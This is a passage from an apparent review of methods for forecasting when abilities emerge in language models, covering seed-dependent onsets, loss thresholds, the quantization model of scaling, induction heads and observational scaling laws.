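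Their method, rBridge, measures the small model's loss on worked solutions written by a much stronger model, giving more weight to the tokens that the strong model was most sure of. Over six tests, the resulting curves predicted the large models' scores with average errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points. Fine-tuning the small model's checkpoints and using their accuracy was among the worst of the alternatives. This result is evidence against using fine-tuned accuracy as a direct stand-in for a large model's score, but it is weaker evidence about Snell and colleagues' forecasts because Koh and colleagues didn't fit an emergence law.

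rBridge can't forecast a first onset either, because fitting its curve requires scores from the large models. It is more useful to a developer who has already trained one large model and wants to try different data. Koh and colleagues fitted a curve on one corpus and used it, without refitting, to predict how a 7-billion-parameter model would do on another.

Another approach is to break the task into steps. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on problems that require several steps of reasoning about Korean culture. Overall scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training compute, by the paper's estimate, and then rose sharply. The team fitted straight lines to the scores of the 14 weakest models and used them to predict the scores of the other five. The predictions were accurate for every intermediate step but failed for the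 final one, which in one set of problems was only a simple division.

The paper's explanation is that errors accumulate from step to step, and that smaller steps would show steady progress throughout. That may be right, but the final step determines whether the answer is correct, and the forecast missed that step. The intermediate steps could still give early warning, since a model that is improving at all of them is probably getting closer to answering correctly.

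The most careful forecast so far is based on a component inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. A model with this ability that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" when "A" appears again. Small transformers usually learn this after forming a previous-token head, a component that passes information from each token to the next. Howe trained 30 small models with the same configuration and different seeds, so a forecast based on configuration alone would have given the same onset time for all of them. Howe instead used the time at which each model's previous-token head formed to forecast when induction would appear. The rank correlation was 0.977, and the median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15% of training.

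Howe also tested for false alarms, which the work on fine-tuning did not do. In an artificial language where looking at the previous token is useful for other reasons, the component formed in all ten models that had been prevented from learning induction. A stricter signal, which combined the component with other parts of the mechanism, gave no false alarms. Howe's paper is a single-author preprint about small models, and it studies an ability whose mechanism researchers already understood, whereas for most benchmark abilities nobody knows which component to watch.

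### What each method needs, and how far it has reached

| Method | What a forecaster needs | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| PassUntil | An automatic answer checker and up to 100,000 attempts per question | Tests where guessing sometimes works, and abilities that speed up |
| Slice-and-Sandwich | Questions that vary in difficulty, and models close enough to the onset for the curves to have begun turning | Tests where all questions are about equally hard |
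| Fine-tuning | Training examples for the task, and several checkpoints of one model | Tasks with few or no examples, and possibly tasks that combine many skills |
| Internal precursor | A known mechanism and access to the model during training | Most abilities, whose mechanisms are unknown |

The requirements are hardest to meet for the abilities people most want warning of. Snell and colleagues mention deception and help with biological weapons as examples. Neither has an answer key that a program could use to grade 100,000 attempts, and gathering enough examples to fine-tune on would be difficult or dangerous. Snell and colleagues also say that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which may have to combine many skills in one task.

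Snell and colleagues forecast an onset on MMLU across a 4.3-fold increase in compute, the longest range over which any of these studies has forecast an onset and checked it. Berti and colleagues criticise the method because it can't anticipate abilities in models that are orders of magnitude larger. A 4.3-fold range might not have been enough to foresee PaLM's success on Word in Context from GPT-3's flat scores, since PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 covered a thousand-fold increase in compute, but for problems that its small models could already solve.

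The MMLU forecast was also made after the fact, because the larger OpenLLaMA models already existed and the team used those models' scores to choose the tests. Hu and colleagues describe their HumanEval forecast as made before training, but they report two forecasts for each test and don't mention recording either in advance. Howe registered a blind test in advance, but only for small models. The APPS forecast is the only one about a larger model that nobody had yet trained, and it remains unconfirmed.

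## Repeated training runs with different random seeds

Developers usually train a large model only once, so a plot of score against model size normally shows a single run at each size. The result of a run depends partly on its random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. If the seed has a large effect, a jump in score between two sizes may only reflect an unlucky seed for the smaller model. A developer who retrained the models with new seeds might see the jump at another size, or not at all.

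### Runs that learn a skill and runs that don't

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers on two artificial tasks, using 250 seeds at each model size for counting and 200 for addition. The counting models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on producing sequences of 60. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on adding 40-digit numbers.

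At many sizes the scores formed two clusters. Some runs could handle the longer problems and others mostly failed, although the models differed only in their seed. The team then drew a scaling curve for each seed by joining its runs at different sizes. Some curves jumped suddenly and others rose steadily. The same seed gives a larger network entirely different initial parameters, so each curve is in effect a series of independent draws. A jump appears wherever one draw comes from the low cluster and the next from the high one.

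Exact-match scoring doesn't explain the clusters. On the addition task, they still appeared when the team scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a measure with no cut-off between right and wrong.

A third task was turning statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead would write "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, and the test used sentences on which they differ. The three-layer models' scores formed a single cluster around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. The larger models did better overall, but the result of a single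 run was less useful for predicting the others.

### How gradual odds produce a sudden jump

Suppose a successful run scores 90% on some task, a failed run scores 0%, and the probability of success rises steadily across four model sizes.

| Model size | Probability of success | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.2 | 18% | 0% |
| Second | 0.4 | 36% | 0% |
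| Third | 0.6 | 54% | 90% |
| Largest | 0.8 | 72% | 90% |

The average rises by 18 points from each size to the next, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90% between the second and third sizes.

A developer who trains one model at each of the four sizes has about a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump. That jump most often comes between the second and third sizes, but more than half the time it comes one step earlier or later, so two developers with the same recipe could report different onsets. There is also a 39% chance that a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded, which would look like inverse scaling or noise. In the remaining 8%, all four models succeed or all four fail.

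The addition results followed this pattern fairly closely. As models grew, the most common score jumped, while the average rose more smoothly. The share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs also rose gradually, except that successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads in the experiments that varied width. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. On counting, one-layer models failed on long sequences at every width, even though they were nearly perfect at the lengths seen in training.

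So a sudden change occurred, but at a smaller model size than a typical run would suggest. The lay summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* says that the switch "isn't really sudden at all". That description fits the rising odds of success, but not the point at which success first becomes possible.

Changes in a run's chance of success can also produce U-shaped scaling. As the counting models got wider, the average score over all runs fell and then recovered, but the average among runs that scored above 50% kept rising. The overall average dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded for a while.

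### Eighty restarts of a language model

Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated repeated runs with two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. They did this 80 times per setting.

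| Model | MMLU questions in the training data | MMLU scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Over 20% | All around 25% or higher |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | All around 25% or higher |

The smaller model's two clusters at 10% MMLU data also appeared in its loss on the MMLU test, which is a continuous metric. The team checked them with a dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak. The p-value was below 0.001, so a single-peaked distribution would rarely have produced results like these. At 5%, the loss also showed clusters among the failed runs that were not visible in accuracy.

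Most of the gap between the clusters comes from learning the answer format. A model that picks letters at random scores 25%, so a model near 0% is not answering with a valid letter. Some runs in the upper cluster scored above 25%, so they had also recovered some of the original model's knowledge. But most of the gap is below chance, and so before the onset. A test program that compared only the probabilities of the four letters would probably have given the failed runs about 25%, making the two clusters much harder to tell apart by accuracy.

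The experiment shows that chance can decide whether a model relearns to use knowledge it already has. It is weaker evidence about full pre-training. All 80 runs kept the same lower layers, which would differ between real training runs, so the experiment may understate the role of chance. But the extra training was short, and a failed run might have caught up if it had continued. The larger model's greater reliability may not come from size alone, because it went through its training data five times and the smaller model only twice.

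The 80 training losses formed a smooth distribution with a single peak. Nothing in its shape would have told a forecaster that the runs had split into two groups on MMLU. (Successful runs could still have had slightly lower losses on average, since a single peak doesn't rule that out.)

### Full training runs are mostly stable

Results vary less across repeated pre-training runs. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of each of five small Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, changing the initial parameters and data order each time. With the originals, this made ten runs per size and 50 in total.

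Runs of the same size generally got similar scores. On four tests where all the models beat chance, the team looked for runs that ended more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They found only two, both with 410 million parameters. Both also had loss spikes (sudden rises in the loss during training), so a developer watching the loss would have had a sign that something was wrong.

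These results are weaker evidence about onset. On four harder tests, including ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, models of every size stayed at chance, and ten runs at chance will have similar scores whether or not the ability would later appear at random. On easier tests, accuracy began to improve after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, regardless of model size or seed. But the team tested no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 3,000, so runs could have started improving at quite different times in that interval. The wide spacing also leaves it unclear whether onset on these tests depends on loss or on the number of tokens, since larger models have a lower loss after the same number of steps.

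Larger models have been fairly stable too. The table gives the standard deviation across the ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.1% | 0.1 |
| MMLU, full-text answers | 37.5% | 0.1 |
| MMLU, letter answers | 25.9% | 0.5 |
| HumanEval | 11.9% | 1.8 |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 0.5 |

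The GSM8K row is the most informative, because chance accuracy is practically zero and the models had only just begun to solve problems. If half the runs had scored 0% and the other half 8%, the standard deviation would have been about 4 points, so the reported standard deviation rules out such a split. A split might be more likely on the letter format of MMLU, but the models were still at chance there. Madaan and colleagues saw a jump on that format only in a single 13-billion-parameter run, and nobody knows whether ten such runs would have jumped together. All ten smaller models also trained on the data in the same order, which removes one source of random variation.

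*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three 3-billion-parameter models trained with different seeds, although their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even when the data order was fixed. HellaSwag scores and perplexity on Wikipedia text were relatively stable in the same models.

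An average score over many questions can be stable across runs even if chance determines which skills each run learns. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each requiring a different skill that a run has an independent 50% chance of learning. The standard deviation of scores across runs would be about 1.6 percentage points. If all 1,000 questions depended on one skill, such as answering with a letter, about half the runs would fail them all. This may be why the clusters appeared on narrow tasks and on MMLU's format, while most benchmark scores varied little between runs.

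The Pythia runs fit this explanation. On ARC-Easy and SciQ, agreement between models trained with different seeds was only about halfway between chance and perfect. For two models that choose each of four options equally often, that means giving the same answer to about 62% of questions. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, but *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that simple skills depended on the seed in these same runs.

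How much results vary between seeds also depends on the kind of test. Zhao and colleagues found the clearest clusters on problems unlike the training examples. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes small models in which the initial parameters and data order didn't affect accuracy on familiar kinds of data but could change accuracy on unfamiliar kinds by more than 90%. Ordinary benchmarks may look stable partly because pre-training covers so much similar text.

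The random seed may also matter less in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared next-token predictions across seeds. The predictions became more alike early in training, then diverged. They slowly converged again in larger models but not in the smallest. Many abilities depend on rare words and content words, such as nouns, and predictions of these remained less consistent than predictions of common words.

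### Onset as a probability

Du and colleagues' definition of a loss threshold has a score at chance above the threshold and rising below it. If the seed matters, the definition needs a probability:

score = f(L) with probability p(L), and chance otherwise

Here p(L) is the share of runs that have gained the ability by the time their loss reaches L, and f(L) is the score of those runs. Du and colleagues' version is the special case in which p jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. If p rises gradually, the threshold is a range of losses over which success becomes likely.

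Suppose a developer expects a new model to reach a loss at which p is 0.7, successful runs score 35% on a four-option test, and the others score 25% by chance. The average is 0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 25, or 32%, but few runs would score close to that. A more useful forecast would give a 70% chance of about 35% and a 30% chance of no visible ability. Zhao and colleagues likewise argue that forecasters have to predict both how likely a run is to succeed and how well a successful run will perform.

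How much this changes a compute forecast depends on how quickly p rises as the loss falls. If p goes from 10% to 90% between 2.25 and 2.15 nats, a 90% chance would take 3.7 times as much compute as a 10% chance, by the earlier estimate for these two losses. Du and colleagues' three long runs all began to improve on MMLU and GSM8K at about the same loss. This suggests that p doesn't rise over a very wide range of losses on those tests, but three runs are too few to show much more.

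Random variation in the loss itself is a smaller problem. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final losses of 300-million-parameter models trained with different seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.008. If an ability appears at a loss 0.5 nats above the irreducible loss, an error of that size changes the estimate of the compute needed to reach that loss by about 10%. So if runs gain an ability at very different times, the cause is probably something the average loss doesn't measure.

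Estimating p takes many runs. If four runs out of ten succeed, p could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. Repeated runs of small models might give early warning, because in Zhao and colleagues' experiments the first successes came well before most runs succeeded. If 5% of runs succeed at some size, a single run will almost certainly miss the ability, but 60 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one success. This method is similar to counting rare correct answers, but the developer counts successful models instead. Zhao and colleagues did not test it for forecasting, and it can't work below the minimum capacity, where every run fails.

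Sometimes the seed affects only when an ability appears. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that induction heads, the components that repeat earlier patterns, formed at similar times across three seeds in each of six training setups. All 30 of Howe's main models learned induction, and the slowest took 1.31 times as many steps as the fastest. Howe could therefore forecast a 300-step range for when each run would learn induction, instead of a probability that it would. The ranges included the true onset in all 15 runs held back for testing. On two new setups, they included it in all 10 runs of one and 9 of 10 runs of the other.

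Developers of large models can't check a probability this way, because a single successful run is compatible with a forecast of either 30% or 90%. They would have to collect forecasts for many abilities and see whether about 70% of those given a 70% chance appeared. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls repeated runs too expensive at large scale and instead estimates noise from the last few checkpoints of a single run. This helps judge small differences in score, but if runs fall into two clusters, the last checkpoints of one run will normally all be in the same cluster.

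## Why smooth loss can contain sudden steps

Training loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns each skill suddenly, as long as there are many skills and each helps with only a small share of the text. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a formula under which the average loss follows a power law and individual abilities change suddenly.

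### A power law made of steps

The formula depends on three assumptions. A network either has a skill or lacks it, with nothing in between. Networks learn skills in order of usefulness, beginning with those that help most often. And usefulness falls as a power law, so the skill in place k on the list helps with a share of tokens equal to

p(k) = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1.

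Suppose that each token depends on exactly one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on that token from b to a. A network with the first n skills pays a on every token, plus an extra b − a on each token that needs a skill further down the list:

L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

For large n, the sum in brackets is close to the integral of p(k) from n to infinity, which is n^(−α) / (α × ζ(α+1)). The loss is therefore approximately

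L(n) = a + c × n^(−α), with c = (b − a) / (α × ζ(α+1))

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to network size, and the loss follows a power law in size with exponent α. The table uses the Chinchilla exponent for size, 0.34, and an invented saving (b − a) of 3 nats per token.

| Skills learned | Loss above the floor a (nats) | Fall in loss from the next skill (nats) |
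|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.00008 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.000004 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.0000002 |

Every skill arrives suddenly, but after the first few hundred the steps are far too small to see on a loss curve.

The same reasoning covers training data. Suppose a network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. Skill k comes up D × p(k) times in D tokens of text, so the last skill learned, n, satisfies D × p(n) = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)) and gives an exponent for data of α/(α+1). If α is 0.34, that exponent is 0.25, which is fairly close to the printed Chinchilla value of 0.28. But the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues has exponents of about 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data, whereas the theory predicts a smaller exponent for data than for size. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many earlier studies and found them too scattered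 to confirm or refute the prediction.

### How well the theory fits

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset that meets their assumptions. In each of its 500 subtasks, a network must determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-bit string is odd or even. Some subtasks come up much more often than others, following a power law with α set to 0.4. The average loss of small networks fell roughly as a power law, while the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The theory predicts an exponent of 0.29 for training steps, but the measured exponent was 0.45 because the networks learned rare subtasks sooner than expected.

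The pattern is less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues measured the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills, though they concede that it may be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process. They had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

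"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also looked for individual skills in a language model. It took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped those that would push the model's parameters in similar directions during training. One group consisted of numbers that continue a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell as a power law with an exponent of 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The theory predicts 1.08 from Pythia's losses. This is weak support for the theory, because most groups contained predictions of a single token, and word frequencies follow a power law with an exponent near 1 anyway. On the artificial dataset, where the true exponent was 1.4, the method gave about 1.1.

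Other mechanisms can also produce a power law in the loss, so a power law alone is not evidence for the theory. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues in which the loss followed a power law even though the data, such as random walks on graphs, had no explicit power-law structure. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. For Pythia, the theory overestimates it, predicting an exponent of 0.077, while Michaud and colleagues measured 0.037 to 0.06. *Physics of Skill Learning* proposes an alternative in which skills depend on one another.

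### How a threshold can appear anyway

A skill that reduces the loss by 3 nats on one token in 100,000 lowers the average loss by only 0.00003 nats, far less than the usual difference between runs with different random seeds. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Kangaslahti and colleagues tracked the loss on separate groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the overall average had obscured.

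The average loss can still show how far down the list a network has got, provided the list is always the same. In the formula, the loss depends only on n, whether the network stopped at n skills because it was small or because it had seen little text. In the table's example, the skill that helps with one token in 100,000 is roughly number 2,100, and networks of every size learn it when their loss is about 0.19 nats above the floor. The skill itself contributes almost nothing to that loss, which reflects how many other skills the network has already learned.

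This would explain why models of different sizes trained on the same data can share a loss threshold. It would also explain why the threshold moves when the data changes, since a different corpus changes how often each skill helps, which reorders the list of skills.

Unrelated abilities could also seem to share one threshold. As the loss in the example falls from 0.24 to 0.19 nats above the floor, the number of skills nearly doubles, so hundreds of skills begin within 0.05 nats of one another. This may partly explain why exam questions and mathematical word problems both began to improve at a loss of about 2.2 in Du and colleagues' models.

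Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. In their theory, the data needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to that frequency. If the estimated frequency is off by a factor of two, the data estimate is off by a factor of two and the model size estimate by about 1.7, so the compute estimate is off by about 3.4. A forecast with that much error would still be usable, and it wouldn't require a model that already has the ability. But there is no established way to count the tokens in a corpus that a skill such as algebra would help predict.

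### Whether models learn in the same order

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that models learn skills in the same order. They used 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, naming a country's capital or turning "run" into "running". They tracked models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, over up to a trillion training tokens, and recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task.

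The models gained abilities in a similar order. Copying came early, followed by changes of word form, then translation, with the harder tasks last. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 for two 7-billion-parameter models, one of which was trained on a mixture with much more code than the other.

This is better evidence for a rough order than for an exact one. The tasks range from trivial to fairly hard, so a good part of the agreement arises because copying is easier than arithmetic for all the models. Tasks that a model never mastered tied for last in its order, which probably raises the correlation too. The agreement was much weaker when Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score.

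The similarity of a model's internal activations across tasks could also be used to predict how its score on a task would change during training. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. But the method uses activations from questions the model answers correctly, so it can't predict an ability that no model has yet.

### Steps large enough to see

A few skills help with so much text that learning them visibly changes the average loss. The best-known example is continuing repeated patterns, which transformers do with induction heads. These are a type of attention head, the part of a transformer that sets how much each token draws on every earlier token. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for induction heads in 34 transformers during training.

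Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from context by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. Early in training, the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats easier to predict. This advantage rose to roughly 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump where the loss briefly fell faster. The researchers note that the emergence of arithmetic, by contrast, would be "microscopic on the loss curve".

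Predictions of individual tokens show what the models had learned. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they became much better at completing the name "Dursleys" when it had already appeared in the text. They also became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier.

Several results suggest that induction heads caused the improvement. Models with one layer can't form these heads, and they showed neither the bump nor much benefit from context. When the team altered the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the heads from small trained models took away much of the benefit from context. For large models the evidence is only correlational, and the team had as few as 15 checkpoints per model.

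It is unclear whether loss predicts when induction heads form. Models of different sizes formed them within roughly the same range of training tokens, even though their losses differ after the same number of tokens. But the amount of training data doubles over that range, so the range is too wide to show whether loss or the amount of data matters more.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar step in BERT, a model that fills in hidden words instead of continuing a text. The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps in all three seeds. At the start of the drop, some attention heads began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Shortly afterwards, the models became better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, so a developer watching the attention heads would have had some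 warning of this ability. The changes in attention and in grammatical ability were both abrupt even under continuous metrics.

The team also trained models with a reward or a penalty for this kind of attention. Each question in the grammar test is a choice between two sentences, so guessing would score 50%.

| Attention between grammatically related words | Loss after 100,000 steps | Grammar score |
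|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalising the attention pattern throughout training prevented the jump in grammar, which is good evidence that the models needed the pattern to learn grammar. In the middle rows, the model with the reward had a much higher loss than the model with the penalty, but it was better at grammar. So a loss threshold for an ability may not hold when the training objective changes, even if the data and architecture stay the same.

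### Sudden starts traced to attention

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues looked for abilities that appear suddenly in the Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size. They tested whether a model's most probable next token was correct on four simple tasks: copying a string, completing a word that appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and indirect object identification. In the last task, the model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

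For each model, the team searched for the first checkpoint that got the answer right. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints, typically 1,000 training steps apart. The timing of the jump varied between seeds, but it came earlier on average in larger models. All ten seeds learned to copy the string at 160 and 410 million parameters.

Larger models gain abilities in fewer steps, which fits the idea that abilities begin at a certain loss, because larger models also have a lower loss after the same number of steps. Differences between seeds in when abilities begin fit this idea less well, because models of the same size have nearly the same loss at a given step.

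To find out what had changed, the team took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that succeeded and inserted them into the checkpoint before it, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged. Doing this for 16 heads recovered most of the increase in the probability of the correct token. In the copying task, one of the important heads attended to the previous token and another attended to the token to copy. On the sentence about Mary and John, one head shifted its attention from "John" to "Mary".

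The earlier checkpoint could therefore do nearly everything except attend to the right tokens. The result is partly due to selection, though, because the team chose the 16 heads for how much each one helped on the same prompt. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of heads for different copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random sets, so the models seem to reuse only some heads across prompts. The ability also began at different times on different prompts, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually than the probability on any one of them.

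### What makes a pattern hard to find

Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on two artificial tasks for which the ideal attention pattern is known, because nobody knows it for ordinary text. In one task, the model is given a row of random bits and must produce a second row. Each new bit is 1 if the number of ones in certain positions of the first row is odd. With 16 bits per row and three positions for each new bit, the loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the model learned which positions determined one more bit. The order in which it learned the bits varied with the random seed.

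The difficulty depended on the length of the row and on how many positions each new bit depended on. With rows of 8 bits, the models learned the task however many positions mattered. With 16 bits, they had the most trouble when about half of the positions mattered. With 32 bits, they learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each new bit depended on a single position or on all of them.

The other task was to predict rows of cells in which each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. The relevant cells are always close together, but the flat stretch at the start of training still grew with the length of the row. With 512 cells per row, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When the team added a bonus to the attention scores at the right positions, the flat stretch shrank to about 100 steps at every length, so the main obstacle had been learning which positions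 to attend to.

Architecture affected the outcome too. Models with more attention heads learned faster. An MLP-Mixer, which doesn't use attention, learned the bit task far faster than a transformer but did worse on the cells. Mamba did worse than the transformer on both tasks, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found little difference between the two designs at equal loss on general text.

### Abilities that need several skills

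A model can suddenly become able to do a task that needs several skills, even if each skill improves gradually. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) studied this in image generators that were trained on a small artificial world and had to combine concepts in ways not seen in training. The chance of success on a combination depended on the product of the model's progress on each concept. Exact-match scores on long answers jump for the same reason, because the chances of getting each token right multiply.

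Partial credit for the answer might not reveal the progress, but testing each skill separately could. In an example Chen and colleagues give from BIG-bench, only large models could find a checkmating move, but smaller models had been getting steadily better at suggesting legal moves.

On this theory, an ability that combines several skills appears late and then improves steeply. A forecaster could estimate when it will appear by forecasting each skill and multiplying the results. If skills are all-or-nothing, as Michaud and colleagues assume, the ability appears when the model learns the last of those skills.

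*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) predicts, according to Liu and colleagues' summary, that as loss falls, a model's competence at combinations of skills improves at the same rate as its competence at single skills. Combinations would then not lag behind single skills, contrary to what the multiplication suggests.

Liu and colleagues found that models mastered a combined task no earlier than either of its parts in 54 of 76 cases. One such task was to turn "run" into "running" and then write it in capitals. In 19 cases, models mastered the combination before one of the parts, and in 3 before both. But the 54 cases include any ties, which are likely with about 20 checkpoints per model, so these counts don't show how long after the parts models master the combination.

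Daniels and colleagues found a clearer gap in OLMo checkpoints on a translation task presented through examples. The models could continue a translation from a given first token before they could produce that token themselves. Scoring only complete answers would miss the earlier ability.

### From simple patterns to exam questions

The best causal evidence comes from small models and simple tasks. The largest model in the attention-transplant experiments had 410 million parameters. No Pythia model beats chance on MMLU or GSM8K, so researchers can't use Pythia's checkpoints to study what changes inside a model when it begins to answer exam questions or solve math problems. They have not yet linked the loss threshold for either kind of test to a mechanism.

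The bend in the MMLU curve suggests that many questions share some requirement, possibly the ability to answer with a letter. If each question needed its own fact and a model learned the facts one at a time, the average score would rise gradually from early in training. The two OLMo 2 models have checkpoints from before and after their scores rose in the letter format. Transplanting attention patterns between those checkpoints would test whether the models already had the knowledge and lacked only a way to choose the letter.

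## What released models show

Developers of the leading models rarely publish their pre-training losses, and those they publish are measured on different texts with different tokenizers. Outsiders can measure an open model's loss, but Patel and colleagues found that loss on ordinary web text was a poor way to rank reasoning models from different developers. Researchers who compare released models therefore mostly use training compute, which they can often estimate, or the models' scores on other tests.

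### Forecasts across developers

In 2024, David Owen fitted a single curve to models from several developers:

score = σ(β × log C + α)

where C is training compute, α and β are constants for each benchmark, and σ is the logistic (S-shaped) function. According to Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Owen found this shape the most accurate. When Owen extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute, the forecasts missed by about 6 percentage points on average for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult BIG-bench tasks, and by about 18 points for single tasks. Gadre and colleagues had a similar experience with their 17 tasks. A miss of 18 points on one task is large enough to get the onset of an ability wrong.

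Some of that error arises because developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. To account for this, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced compute with a few ability factors. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that best capture the differences between models.

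The first factor captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three captured about 97%. The first is roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. With one factor S instead of three, the method comes down to two formulas:

S = θ × log C + ν

score on a new task = σ(β × S + α)

Each family has its own θ and ν, but all families share α and β for a given task. Within most families, the first factor rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

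As an invented example, suppose S is log₁₀ C − 22 in family A and log₁₀ C − 21.5 in family B, and the score on a task is σ(4 × (S − 1)).

| Ability factor S | Score on the task | Compute needed, family A | Compute needed, family B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 × 10²² | 3.2 × 10²¹ |
| 0.5 | 12% | 3.2 × 10²² | 1 × 10²² |
| 1 | 50% | 1 × 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²² |
| 1.5 | 88% | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²³ |

Scores from model families A and B fall on a single curve when plotted against S, but on two separate curves when plotted against compute. At 10²³ operations, for example, a model from family A scores 50% and one from family B scores 88%.

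This is a two-step forecast with S in place of loss. S comes from a model's own benchmark scores, so a forecaster can calculate it only after someone has trained and tested the model. To predict S for a model that doesn't exist yet, the forecaster has to extend the line for its family, which requires several smaller models built by the same recipe.

### Emergent tasks and the ability factors

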